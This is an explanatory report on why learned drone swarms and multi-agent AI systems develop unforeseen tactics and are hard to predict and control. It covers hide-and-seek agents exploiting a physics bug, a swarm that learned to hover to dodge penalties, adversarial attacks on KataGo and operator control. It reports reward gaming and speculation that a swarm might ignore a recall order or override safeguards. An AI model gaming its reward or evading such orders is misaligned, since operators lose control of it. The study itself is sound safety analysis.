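The best-documented case is a simulated game of hide-and-seek. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained agents at OpenAI to play it in teams of one to three. The arena contained walls, movable boxes and two ramps, and agents could grab objects or lock them in place. At each step the hiders got +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers got the opposite. A game lasted 240 steps, and for the first 40% the seekers couldn't move and nobody scored. Agents got no points just for touching a box or a ramp.

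The agents trained by self-play and went through six phases:

1. Seekers chased and hiders ran away.
2. After about 25 million games, hiders began to build forts by pushing boxes together and locking them.
3. Some 75 million games later, seekers moved ramps up to the forts and jumped in.
4. After another 10 million, hiders dragged the ramps to the edge of the arena and locked them there before building.
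5. By 380 million games in total, seekers were bringing a box to a locked ramp, climbing onto the box and riding it to the fort.
6. Hiders responded by locking every box before they built their fort.

The researchers had expected the fourth phase to be the last. According to Quanta Magazine, they had predicted hiding, chasing and fort-building, but not box-riding. Box-riding was possible because the simulator let an agent push itself along even when it was not standing on the ground, so an agent that gripped the box beneath it could drive the box around. OpenAI later wrote that its staff hadn't known the environment supported some of these strategies.

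The forts and ramps count as unforeseen but welcome, whereas riding boxes exploits an error in the simulated physics. Baker and colleagues also saw hiders leave the arena while shielding themselves with boxes, despite a penalty of 10 for leaving.

In one variant of the game, three hiders had to protect food from two seekers. The researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, during the preparation time, when the seekers could not move, two hiders pushed them into a corner. The third hider followed at a distance, then fetched a box and walled the seekers in without blocking its teammates' way out. The researchers call this completely surprising. The tactic protects the food very well and breaks no law of the simulated physics, so whether it exploits a gap in the game's design depends on what one thinks the preparation time was for.

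How far the agents got depended on the training setup as well as the reward. All six phases appeared when rooms and objects were randomized, but only two appeared when there were no inner walls and starting positions were fixed. Agents whose critic could not see hidden objects never got past the use of ramps. The experiment is limited as evidence about swarms because the teams were tiny, the physics was simplified, and reaching even the fourth phase took about 132 million games in one measured run. But it is good evidence that a reward with two outcomes can lead to long sequences of tactics that experienced designers fail to predict.

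### The AlphaDogfight Trials (2020)

The best-known military case involved single aircraft. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had eight teams train programs to fly a simulated F-16 in one-on-one gun duels. On 20 August 2020, the program from Heron Systems, a small company, beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0, according to Johns Hopkins APL, the laboratory that hosted the final. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) attributes the result to aggressive and precise manoeuvres.

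The Center for Public Integrity reported that Heron's program turned straight towards its opponent at the start, flew at it head-on while firing, and veered off at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. Against the other programs it scored 213 kills and lost 16 times. The human pilot, who had watched those fights, tried to evade and survived longer in some rounds, but he never fired a shot.

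Pilots in training are normally not allowed to face each other head-on or come within 500 feet of each other. The rule prevents accidents, and it is also useful in combat, because a pilot who destroys an enemy at very short range may fly into the debris. The Center for Public Integrity attributes the program's boldness to its lack of an instinct for self-preservation. But designers can easily include a penalty for losing the aircraft in the reward. That penalty doesn't account for dangers the simulator leaves out. If the simulator left out debris, the program faced no penalty for the risk of firing from 100 feet, and its tactic exploited a gap in the simulation. If an uncrewed aircraft were cheap enough to lose, a commander might accept the risk from debris and consider the same tactic a good one.

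The rules did not allow the programs to learn during the contest, the news site DIGIT reported, so Heron's program flew with a fixed policy. Its tactic was new to many observers, but the program had learned it before the contest began. DARPA later tested trained piloting programs in real aircraft. The 2020 duels involved no teamwork, so they are evidence about learned tactics but not about swarms.

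### Learned air combat since 2025

More recent work does involve teams. In the four-stage training by Selmonaj and colleagues, each aircraft has three flying policies, one for attacking, one for getting behind an enemy and one for escaping. A separate "commander" policy, trained on top of them, repeatedly picks one of the three for each aircraft. The commander's reward is 1 to 5 points for a kill, with more for an attack from behind, and minus 5 for losing an aircraft. It contains no term for formations or for helping a teammate.

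The commander trained in fights of three against three. In fights of ten against ten, its team won 83% and lost 11%, while a single network without the two levels won none and lost 94%. This comparison can't show what caused the difference, because the single network also lacked the staged training and league play. The 83% win rate also calls for some caution, because the commander never faced a coordinated team in these tests. The enemy aircraft chose between attacking, positioning and escaping with fixed probabilities.

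Selmonaj and colleagues also trained the commander with two different learning algorithms on the same reward. In fights of three against three, one version won 90% of the time and the other 88%. The first ordered attacks 76% of the time, while the second did so 56% of the time and spent most of the remainder getting into position. Someone who knew only the reward and the win rates would have known little about how either team fought.

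In a companion paper, *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots*, Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025) connected such agents to a simulator that armed forces use, so that people can fly with or against them. The researchers suggest that the agents can generate novel manoeuvres that pilots could learn from, but give no specific example. They also want the agents to support people rather than act autonomously where lives are at stake.

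The closest match to the decoy example comes from Liu and colleagues. In simulated two-against-two fights, one aircraft drew the enemy's fire while the other flanked. The reward has terms for winning, kills, losses, pointing the nose at a nearby enemy, incoming missiles and leaving the combat zone, but none for acting as bait. An aircraft loses points as a missile gets closer, so acting as bait lowers its own score, but it shares in the team's reward for a win.

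This tactic was less surprising than the hide-and-seek trap. Liu and colleagues had said they hoped to see decoy manoeuvres, and they built in roles such as "leader" and "supporter" to encourage an unequal division of labour. They also added a training task that steers the aircraft towards priority targets. The system's 87% win rate was against an opponent that followed fixed rules. The result supports the idea that a decoy tactic can arise without a reward for it, but it doesn't show that one would arise without help from the designers.

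### A swarm that learned to hover

Jiang's paper is more useful than most on learned swarms because it reports at length what didn't work, while most present only a method that did. In its task, twenty-five simulated drones must reach an objective protected by three air-defence sites and three interceptors, while jammers cut their communications. A public US Air Force request for software to plan swarm missions inspired the task, but all the task's numbers are invented.

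At first, every learned policy failed in every run. The drones did not know where the objective was, and the reward penalised them for being anywhere an enemy could detect them, even beyond the range of its weapons. It gave them nothing for completing the mission, and they exploited that gap by learning to hover at a safe distance. Jiang found that longer training did not help.

Jiang then gave the drones the direction of the objective, penalised them only for entering weapon range, and added points for each drone that reached the area. He also required only 30% of the drones to be there at the same time, down from 50%. After these changes, ordinary MAPPO succeeded in 27% of missions without random communication dropouts. Another version, trained with more and more of its radio links cut, succeeded in 35%. A simple hand-written rule that steered the drones to the objective and away from threats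 succeeded in 100%.

The full method combined growing opponent pools, training with cut radio links and a policy that was supposed to follow changing priorities, such as speed or survival. It succeeded in 0% to 1% of missions. This time the reward did favour success, but the swarm hadn't learned to achieve it. Changing the priorities had little effect. About 80% of the drones survived and every mission ran out of time, whether the setting favoured speed or survival.

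Self-play brought no clear benefit. Jiang tested it by freezing the Blue policies and training a new Red opponent to beat each one. A first test had suggested that self-play made Blue about ten times harder to exploit, but that test used the faulty reward, under which both swarms were avoiding the mission in slightly different ways. With the repaired reward, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

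Unexpectedly, the version trained with cut radio links did better as Jiang cut more links in the tests, and it succeeded in 62% of missions with three quarters of them cut. In a second set of runs, the success rate also rose, from 71% to 89%. Jiang suspects that the training made each drone commit to its own route instead of waiting for the others, but he hasn't tested this.

All these runs used one consumer graphics card, and the policies with changing priorities were still improving when training stopped. The failures are therefore weak evidence of what a defence ministry with far more computing power could achieve. But they weaken the assumption that training reliably finds the best-scoring tactic, because it missed a far better one that took only a few lines of hand-written code.

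### Unplanned tactics in other drone teams

Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, trained two drones to race each other in simulation. A drone got 10 points for passing a gate while in the lead, 5 for passing it while behind, and 50 for finishing a lap first, with small deductions for crashes and violent steering. The drones learned to overtake and block each other, although the reward had no term for either. The policies then flew real 32-gram quadcopters without further training.

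Designers usually reward racing drones for every bit of progress towards the next gate. Pasumarti and colleagues argue that this discourages blocking and overtaking, since both can require a detour. Drones trained with their sparser reward performed better, particularly when there were obstacles on the track. This suggests a trade-off for military designers, because a reward that prescribes behaviour in detail leaves less room for unplanned tactics, including good ones. The races show that unplanned tactics can carry over from a simulator to real aircraft, but the conditions were much easier than on a battlefield. Only two drones competed at a time, indoors, and a camera system gave each one its own exact position and its opponent's.

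Other studies have used only simulation. In *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), three pursuers learned to take turns. One dashed in to attempt a capture while the other two approached more slowly, ready to make a second attempt if it missed. They seldom surrounded the target, which is the tactic many people would have expected. In *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Collaborative UAV Relay Networks under Jamming Atatcks* (2025), relay drones developed a two-phase response to jamming without explicit instruction, as a by-product of a reward that balanced data throughput against safety.

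*Co-Evolving Complexity* (2025) reports how often such tactics appeared in 100 independent runs in which attackers and defenders trained against each other. Trained attackers moved in tandem in over 98% of episodes and flanked in over 94%, while agents that moved at random hardly did either. The defenders learned to spread out in response. The comparison shows that training produced the tactics, though almost any competent team would look organised next to random movement. The counts also cover only four behaviours that the researchers had defined, so they would not include a tactic that nobody had recognised.

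### Klare's claim

Michael Klare, an emeritus professor of peace and world security studies, argues in *Will AI Weapons of War Start Communicating with Each Other?* that a swarm of autonomous weapons might jointly adopt tactics that none of its members was programmed to perform. He expects tactics that human pilots could not conceive or copy, and fears unintended escalation, even to nuclear war. He also wonders whether a swarm might override its safeguards or turn on its own side. He refers to limited test data but doesn't identify any of the tests.

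The evidence supports his central claim. The hiders that trapped the seekers and the aircraft that served as bait both used joint tactics that nobody had programmed, and the racing drones show that unprogrammed tactics can work outside a simulator. None of this evidence comes from a large armed swarm, but the mechanism doesn't depend on size or weapons. It requires only that a tactic the designers didn't specify can earn the reward, and that training happens to find that tactic.

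Klare's picture of how it would happen fits the evidence less well. He imagines weapons that consult one another in flight and choose a new plan together, whereas each hider acted on its own observations, and their teamwork came from having trained together. Cutting the radio links between drones would therefore not rule out joint tactics, although agents that can communicate sometimes invent their own signals. The timing also differs, because Heron's program had its head-on attack before the contest began, and the racing drones had their tactics before they left the simulator. With a frozen policy, designers thus have some chance to discover a tactic before anyone uses it, if they simulate the right situation and watch closely. They have less chance with tactics that appear only in conditions they never simulated.

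Most of the learned tactics also look familiar. Soldiers have long flanked, baited and blocked one another, and a human pilot can fly head-on at an opponent, though the training rules forbid it. Riding on boxes is as alien as Klare suggests, but it depended on a physics error that would not occur on a real battlefield.

Klare's fear of escalation is harder to judge. The decoy example shows how escalation could happen. If the reward includes no penalty for striking a communications site that also serves nuclear forces, nothing in training discourages the swarm from doing so. This is inferred from how training works, because none of these experiments included civilians or a risk of escalation. There is at least as much evidence that a swarm might hover uselessly, as Jiang's did, but Klare doesn't consider that possibility.

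Whether a swarm could override a safeguard depends on how its designers build the safeguard. If an order to return to base exists only as a penalty in the reward, the swarm may ignore the order whenever doing so earns more reward overall, as some hiders left the arena despite the penalty for leaving. If separate software enforces the order, a policy like the one Liu and colleagues trained cannot switch it off, because it can only choose among eleven manoeuvres and a missile launch. There is less assurance of this for a swarm controlled by a language model that can write its own commands.

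## Why the behaviour of interacting learners is hard to forecast

Even a designer who knows the reward, the simulator and the training algorithm will find it hard to work out roughly what a single agent will learn. The task is much harder when several agents learn at once, and harder still when an enemy partly determines what the swarm will face.

### Each learner changes the others' surroundings

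A drone's surroundings include the other drones. Suppose a simulator has two drones, and P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) is its rule for the probability of each next state. If the second drone follows the policy π₂, the first drone in effect faces the rule

P₁(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ π₂(a₂ | o₂) P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂)

where the sum runs over the second drone's possible actions a₂, and o₂ is what it observes in state s. The simulator's own rule P stays the same throughout training. But each update to π₂ changes P₁, so whatever the first drone has learned about the results of turning left may no longer be true. Engineers call this non-stationarity.

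Rock-paper-scissors is a simple example of the effect. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. If the second player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, paper scores 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 on average for the first player, rock 0 and scissors −0.25, so the first player learns to choose paper more often. Scissors then has a positive average score for the second player. Once the second player chooses scissors half the time and the other moves a quarter each, paper averages −0.25 for the first player, although the rules have not changed.

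Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, described this process with a pair of replicator equations, which biologists also use for competing populations:

ẋᵢ = xᵢ [ (Ay)ᵢ − x·Ay ]
ẏⱼ = yⱼ [ (Bx)ⱼ − y·Bx ]

Here xᵢ is the probability that the first player chooses move i, yⱼ is the probability that the second player chooses move j, and a dot over a variable means its rate of change. A and B are the two players' payoff tables. (Ay)ᵢ is what move i earns on average against the current opponent, and x·Ay is the first player's average over all its moves. A move therefore becomes more common when it earns more than the player's average. If the first player starts with each move at one third, its average against the rock-heavy opponent is 0 and paper earns 0.25, so the probability of choosing paper grows at ⅓ × 0.25, or about 0.08 per unit of time. A simple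 form of reinforcement learning follows these equations when each update is very small.

The game has one Nash equilibrium, in which both players choose each move a third of the time and neither can gain by changing strategy alone. But two learners who start elsewhere don't reach it. In simulations by Sato and colleagues, they circled around it in a regular pattern, which an observer could still forecast quite well.

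### When learning becomes chaotic

Sato and colleagues then changed the game so that a tie gave one player a small gain ε and the other an equal loss. The game was still zero-sum, meaning one player's gain was always the other's loss, but some of the learning became chaotic. In a chaotic process, tiny differences at the start grow exponentially, even if the process involves no randomness.

In one set of runs with ε = 0.5, the second player always started from the same mixture, and the first player started with rock at 50%, paper at a few per cent and scissors making up the rest. Learning was chaotic when paper started at 1%, 2%, 3% or 4%, and regular at 5%. In the 1% case, the gap between two nearly identical runs grew on average like e^(0.062t), doubling about every 11 units of time. Measuring the starting point twice as accurately would therefore extend the forecast by only about 11 units.

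As with the mean-field forecasts, the average stayed predictable. The players' long-run average payoff was the same as at the equilibrium, though individual rounds differed from it considerably.

Adding a player can be enough to cause chaos. *Generalized Hamiltonian Dynamics and Chaos in Evolutionary Games on Networks* (Griffin, Semonsen and Belmonte, 2020) reports that when ties score zero, two learners never become chaotic, but three who all play one another can.

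These are tiny games, and one might suspect that they are special. To find out what is typical, Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, generated random payoffs for games with two players and 50 moves each. Each learner keeps a score Qᵢ for every move and updates it by

Qᵢ(t+1) = (1 − α) Qᵢ(t) + Σⱼ Πᵢⱼ yⱼ(t)

where Πᵢⱼ is the payoff of move i against move j. The learner then chooses move i with a probability proportional to e^(βQᵢ). The number α is the rate at which old results fade from the score, and β is how strongly the learner favours moves with high scores. A third number, Γ, describes how the two players' payoffs are related. It is −1 in a zero-sum game and 0 when the payoffs are unrelated.

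Learning tended to settle when the game was close to zero-sum and memories were short. With unrelated payoffs and long memories, the strategies usually cycled or became chaotic. In the most chaotic example, a move could be very likely for a short time and then drop to a probability as low as 10⁻⁷². Galla and Farmer argue that even a careful observer could not collect enough data to predict such behaviour from past behaviour, and they conjecture that no learning algorithm would settle in some games. But their results suggest that α, β and Γ together give a good idea of whether learning will settle, even if nobody can predict what a chaotic learner will do next.

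Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the model to p players. For unrelated payoffs and a very large number of moves, Sanders and colleagues calculated that learning settles on a single outcome only if

α/β > √(e(p − 1))

where e is about 2.718 and β is scaled to the size of the game. The threshold is 1.6 for two players, 4.9 for ten and 16.4 for a hundred. Learners in a larger group therefore have to forget faster, or respond less strongly to their scores, if they are to settle. In zero-sum games, two players settle if they forget at all, while three or more can remain chaotic despite some forgetting.

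The claim about large groups rests mostly on this calculation. The simulations that tested it had two to five players, and with five players the computer could handle only four moves each. The calculated boundary fitted the simulations well for two players and less well for five.

Drones in one swarm usually share a goal, which makes their payoffs positively related. Sanders and colleagues found that such learners mostly reach a stable outcome, but that there may be several, and the starting point decides which one. This might suggest that chaos is a problem only between enemies. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, proved that it isn't. They studied a very large population choosing repeatedly between two routes, each of which gets slower as more of the population uses it. Everyone benefits from spreading out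 properly. If all members learn at the same rate a and start alike, the share x on the first route changes each round to

x′ = x / ( x + (1 − x) e^(a(x − b)) )

where b is the share at which both routes are equally good. Suppose drones are choosing between two corridors, b is 60%, and half of them start in the first corridor. With a = 4, the share goes to 60% in the next round and stays there. With a = 20, it goes from 50% to 88%, then 3%, then almost 100%, then 47%, because nearly all the drones leave the crowded corridor together and crowd the other one.

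Bielawski and colleagues proved that fast enough learning leads to chaos whenever the two routes differ, even if the members learn at different rates. The average share over many rounds still approaches b, but crowding in the corridors leaves the drones worse off on average than if the population had settled.

### How far the models apply to real training

All these models are much simpler than the training of a swarm. The players face the same decision every round, with no map, no changing state and no hidden information. Galla and Farmer's learners are told how well every move would have done, whereas a drone learns only from what it tried. The models also have one probability per move, whereas a neural network's weights affect its behaviour in many situations at once.

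Real training also has features that may prevent chaos. Engineers limit the size of each update, for example through the clipping in MAPPO, whereas Bielawski and colleagues found chaos among fast learners. Engineers also often use one network for the whole team. Jiang's twenty-five drones all flew with the same weights, so they were closer to one learner than to twenty-five. However, each update to a shared network changes the behaviour of all of a drone's neighbours at the same time.

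The models are therefore weak evidence that any particular swarm will train chaotically. They do show that learning can fail to settle for reasons unrelated to noise, poor data or a complicated task, and that knowing all the rules exactly may not be enough to make a long-range forecast.

### Chance in training

Training programs use random numbers to set the starting weights, generate practice missions and choose exploratory actions. A value called the random seed determines the sequence of these numbers. Two training runs can have the same reward, simulator and algorithm and differ only in the seed.

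Suppose two drones often meet head-on in a narrow valley. They earn 1 if both pass on their own right or both on their own left, and nothing if they choose differently. If both currently pass on the right with probability x, the replicator equation becomes

ẋ = x(1 − x)(2x − 1)

This is zero at x = 0.5, positive above it and negative below it. A swarm that happens to start at 51% will end up always passing on the right, and one that starts at 49% always on the left. Neither convention is better, so the designers cannot predict from the reward which one they will get.

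Both swarms would score the same in tests. The difference would matter if an operator replaced lost drones with drones from another training run, since the old and new drones would then turn into each other's paths. It would also matter to anyone who had learned to read the swarm's movements and then received a retrained version.

Jiang's experiments measured how much the seed can affect success rates, rather than conventions. In the second set of runs, five policies trained with ordinary MAPPO succeeded in 36% of missions on average, with a standard deviation of 43 percentage points, so at least one must have succeeded in more than 75% of its missions and at least one in fewer than 15%. Even the average over five seeds wasn't stable, as the version trained with cut radio links did about twice as well in the second set of runs as in the first.

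Longer training might have brought the runs closer together, and the results don't show whether the successful policies flew in similar ways. But the results are a good reason not to treat one training run as typical of a method. If a developer tests one policy and deploys another trained from a new seed, the test may be a poor guide to how the deployed swarm will behave.

### Conditions outside the training range

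A policy's average success depends on how often it meets each kind of condition:

success = Σ p(c) S(c)

Here p(c) is how often condition c occurs, and S(c) is how often the policy succeeds in it. Suppose 95% of the simulated valleys are open and 5% are forested, and the swarm finds the truck in 99% of the open ones and 40% of the forested ones. Its average success rate is 96%. If the swarm is later used where 60% of the valleys are forested, the average falls to 64%, although the policy hasn't changed.

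This is the easy kind of distribution shift, because the designers could have measured both success rates and calculated the new average. But if no simulated valley had snow, they have no S(c) for snow. The weights still produce some action in snow, but training hasn't rewarded any particular response to it, and nobody has checked whether the action makes sense.

Errors can also add up over a mission. If a swarm has a 99% chance at each step of staying in the kind of situation it was trained on, the chance that it stays there for 100 steps in a row is 37%. One drone's unusual behaviour can put other drones in an unfamiliar situation. If snow makes one drone fly strangely, its neighbours have to respond to behaviour that never occurred in training, even if their own cameras are working perfectly.

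*Flying by Inference* (Arshid, Krayani and colleagues, 2026), a study of route planning for drone swarms, says that learned policies often perform poorly in scenarios that differ from their training, but it doesn't measure the effect. Such differences aren't always harmful. Jiang cut at most 60% of the radio links in training, yet the swarm did best in tests with 75% of them cut. Designers may therefore misjudge whether a change in conditions will help or harm a swarm, as well as how large the effect will be.

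### Opponents that look for a weakness

An enemy, unlike the weather, can choose the conditions that suit a swarm least. Developers can train a swarm against simulated opponents, including copies of itself, but they usually can't obtain the enemy's current system or find out what it will do next year.

An adversarial policy is trained to beat one particular opponent, called the victim, using only moves that any player could make. Gleave and colleagues introduced this kind of attack in 2020, against victims that played below human level in simulated robotics tasks. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested whether a much stronger victim could withstand such an attack. They attacked a frozen version of KataGo, which had learned by self-play and was then the strongest Go program available to the public.

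The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. They trained their adversary only in games against KataGo, starting with weaker versions and moving to stronger ones. Their first successful adversary led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, that is, without examining possible continuations before each move. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo.

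Wang and colleagues then added a hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing while doing so could still affect the result. The adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. But when they repeated the training against the protected version, they got a new adversary that used a different method, luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring.

| KataGo's search, in positions examined per move | Games won by the second adversary |
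|---|---|
| none (with the passing rule) | 100% of 1,048 |
| 4,096 (with the passing rule) | 95.7% of 1,052 |
| 1 million | 82% of 50 |
| 10 million | 72% of 50 |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching ten million takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. Search helped, but not enough to be a practical defence, and a drone that has to react within a second has far less time to search.

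Both adversaries are weak enough at Go to lose to human amateurs, and KataGo's record against strong players gave no sign that such a weak player could beat it. KataGo's own estimates gave little warning either. Its estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often fell only one move before it lost the ring. An operator who relied on a swarm's own estimate of success could be misled in the same way.

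An attacker may not need a copy of the system it attacks. Without further training, the second adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other very strong programs. These rates are low, but one of the researchers, an expert player, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his own against a leading KataGo bot online, without help from a computer.

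KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, the old adversary won none of 50 games, even when KataGo examined only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new versions, and it won 47% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. The retrained adversary still used a ring, but in a slightly different way.

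KataGo's developers kept adding ring positions to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports new adversaries that beat the strongest network from the end of 2023 and a stronger one from May 2024. One won 91% of games against the 2023 network when KataGo searched 512 positions per move. It did so by repeatedly getting KataGo to give away two stones, without using a ring. Extra search by KataGo weakened this attack more than the ring attacks, but a human expert could copy these new attacks too.

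The defensive training still helped, because attackers needed more computing than before to win back the same share of games. Wang and colleagues think it plausible that much more of this training could make exploiting KataGo take an impractical amount of computing. They also suggest training against populations of opponents, but Jiang tried roughly this and found no clear benefit.

How much of this carries over to swarms is uncertain. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Their attackers also had a perfect simulator, because the rules of Go fully define the game, and could play as many practice games as their computing budget allowed. An enemy who captured a drone might extract its policy and run it, but would still have to simulate the sensors, the terrain and the other drones accurately enough for the attack to work on the real swarm. The swarm's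 developers face the same difficulty when they try to find weaknesses before an enemy does. Testing can prove that a weakness exists, but testers who find none may simply not have searched long enough.

### Two swarms that react to each other

Even if two opposed swarms each behave moderately in tests, they may not do so when they meet. Suppose two countries have swarms patrolling their common border. Every five seconds, each swarm counts the drones on the other side and sends a fixed multiple of that number to the border:

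Aₙ₊₁ = g Bₙ and Bₙ₊₁ = h Aₙ

A and B are the numbers of drones each side has at the border, and g and h are the two multiples. If a developer tests a swarm with g = 1.1 against ten intruders that don't react, the swarm sends eleven drones, which looks harmless. But if h is also 1.1 and each side starts with ten drones, both have about 31 after one minute and nearly 100 after two. A commander who needs two minutes to notice the build-up, understand it and call the drones back would be dealing with almost ten times as many drones on each side as at the start.

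If h is 0.9 instead, the numbers slowly fall, and after two minutes each side has about nine. The build-up grows if g × h is greater than 1. Each country knows only its own multiple, so testing its own swarm more thoroughly could not tell it whether the build-up will grow.

These numbers are invented, and a trained policy wouldn't necessarily respond in proportion to its inputs. An armed force can also keep some drones on the ground or cap the number allowed near a border. The calculation therefore can't be used to estimate how likely escalation is, but it does show how the escalation Klare feared could happen without a mistaken order or drones inventing a plan together in flight. It could happen even if both swarms followed fixed rules and learned nothing.

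### What freezing a policy removes

Developers can partly solve this problem by freezing the policy before use. The drones then no longer change one another's surroundings by learning, and chaos in the learning process can't alter their behaviour during a mission. Both effects still influence which policy training produces, but developers can then test the finished policy in as many simulated missions as they like.

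Freezing the weights also removes much of the uncertainty from random seeds. Nobody could have predicted before training whether the drones in the valley would learn to pass on the right or the left, but a short test afterwards would show which. The result holds only for that set of weights, so developers would need to repeat the test after every retraining and avoid mixing incompatible versions.

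Freezing a policy does not prepare it for snow, forest or anything else missing from its training. It will respond to a new condition in the same unsuitable way every time, and cannot improve as a policy that keeps learning might. Freezing also does not prevent two swarms from driving each other on, as the border example shows.

Freezing a swarm's weights may even make it more vulnerable to an enemy who looks for weaknesses. The adversaries that beat KataGo trained against a fixed version of it. An enemy who finds a move that defeats a frozen swarm can use it again on the next sortie, and against every other swarm with the same weights, until the developers retrain them.

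Retraining between missions brings back some of the difficulty that freezing removed. If both sides retrain every week on the latest fighting, they are again two learners changing each other's surroundings. Developers then have at most a week to test each version, and they test it against the enemy's behaviour from the week before.

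## What an operator can see, predict and change while a swarm is running

Testing does not reveal everything a swarm will do, so the operator has to deal with unforeseen behaviour during a mission. They must notice that something is going wrong, predict what the swarm will do next and find a command that will help, often within a minute or two and over a poor radio link.

### Four ways to influence a swarm

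Verbruggen describes four ways an operator can control a swarm: choosing another play from the playbook, changing a parameter, steering one drone as a leader, or altering the environment the drones respond to. None of them acts on the swarm as a whole, because only the individual drones run software. An order to spread out has to become a rule in each drone, and the swarm spreads out only if the drones' responses to one another produce that result.

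Choosing a play comes closest to a direct order. The designers have tried each play many times, so an operator can learn what it usually does.

Changing a parameter means resetting a number in the drones' rules, such as the minimum distance they keep from one another or, in a swarm that votes, how readily each drone goes along with the others. Small changes can have large effects, as in the flocking models near the threshold between order and disorder. Because the results are hard to predict, engineers set most parameters during development.

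An operator who steers a leader drone relies on the other drones to follow it or respond to its signals. Continuous steering needs a fast link and constant updates. If a drone flies at 20 metres a second and its position reaches the operator three seconds late, the drone is 60 metres from where it appears to be.

An operator can alter the swarm's environment, usually by adding things that exist only in the drones' software. A virtual pheromone, named after the scent trails of ants, marks an area as worth exploring or not. A beacon directs the drones within its range, and a simulated predator drives them away. Verbruggen considers this method less suitable for novices, because the operator needs a close understanding of how the swarm might respond.

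Trained policies make several of these methods harder to use. A hand-written rule may contain a spacing value that an engineer can change, but a neural network has no such value unless its designers made spacing an input and varied it in training. Even then, the network may barely respond, as Jiang found when he changed his policies' priorities. A human-steered leader or an unfamiliar beacon could also put the other drones in a situation that didn't occur in training. Developers could avoid some of these problems by training a separate policy for each play, but they would still have to test what happens when the swarm switches policies in flight.

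### The right command at the wrong time

A swarm can do better the longer its operator leaves it alone, although roboticists usually assume that neglect makes a robot do worse. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency*, introduced the term "neglect benevolence" for cases in which an operator should let a swarm settle before sending another command.

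Suppose ten drones have split into two groups of five, 600 metres apart. On an order to regroup, each drone calculates the average position of all the drones it can hear, itself included, and flies there at ten metres a second. (The example is invented.)

1. At second 0, the operator sends the order. Every drone can hear the other nine, so they all head for the point halfway between the groups, where they will meet at second 30.
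2. At second 5, an enemy jammer cuts the range of the drones' radios to 300 metres. The two groups can no longer hear each other, but every drone already has its destination.
3. At second 10, the groups are 400 metres apart. The operator's display is five seconds behind and shows 500 metres. The operator thinks the order has failed and sends it again, using a stronger transmitter that the jammer doesn't block.
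4. Each drone recalculates. It now hears only its own group, so it heads for the centre of that group. The groups stay 400 metres apart, and further orders to regroup change nothing while the jamming lasts.

If the operator had waited another six seconds, the groups would have been back in radio range and the second order would have done no harm. Verbruggen mentions a worse case, in which repeated orders to join together split a partly broken-up swarm further. She calls waiting highly counterintuitive and notes that swarms may be unsuitable for tasks that need constant control or quick decisions, including many military ones.

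Walker and colleagues tested operators on a simulated swarm that searched for targets. Communication delays made the swarm harder to control, but a display of its predicted current state helped to remove this effect. They also found evidence of neglect benevolence, but operators used it in two different, equally successful ways, so advising them to wait longer is too simple.

A predictive display needs a model of how the swarm moves. If the swarm uses a trained policy, developers can run a copy of it in a simulator and measure how long the drones usually take to settle after each command. These measurements will be less reliable in conditions the simulator doesn't cover, which is when an operator is most likely to want to intervene.

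### What people notice and what they can predict

To choose a command, an operator needs to know what the swarm is doing now and how it will respond. Verbruggen, citing Roundtree, Goodrich and Adams (2019), reports that operators struggle to form an accurate picture of this. Citing Walker, Lewis and Sycara (2016), she adds that this lack of understanding makes it very difficult to predict a command's exact effect. Operators often judge a swarm by how it looks, but its appearance doesn't always indicate how well it is performing.

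Showing operators less information can sometimes help. In an experiment with a simulated foraging swarm, operators who received only the swarm's centre and average heading did about as well as those who received every robot's position. But a summary can leave out what has gone wrong. In the regrouping example, the swarm's centre stays at the same point whether the two groups meet there or stop 200 metres short of it on either side.

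People can also learn to predict a swarm to some extent. In another simulated task, participants tried to cover as much as possible of an area containing obstacles by choosing between an algorithm that spread the robots out and one that gathered them together. Over 50 trials, their share of correct choices rose from 60% to 80%. With only two algorithms to choose from, guessing would have given about 50%.

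A more recent experiment measured operators' understanding separately from their results. In *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025), 31 people used a tablet to help 20 simulated robots find a target. The robots could find it on their own but didn't know which areas were dangerous. Participants received messages about hazards, marked the affected squares on a map and could swipe to push nearby robots in a chosen direction. The hazards appeared at random, moved around or spread like a fire.

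The researchers measured situation awareness, which has three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. They paused the task from time to time, blanked the screen and asked participants about the situation. Afterwards participants also rated their own awareness in a questionnaire, which combines the ratings as

score = U − (D − S)

where U is how well they felt they understood the situation, D is how much attention it demanded and S is how much attention they had available. The questionnaire can give a high score to someone who is confident but wrong, so the researchers used both measures.

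Wattearachchi and colleagues found that participants with better situation awareness tended to do better at the task, and that perception (noticing what is happening) and projection (predicting what will happen next) mattered most. Participants also improved with practice, but their situation awareness stayed about the same. Improving results are therefore weak evidence that an operator understands the swarm better.

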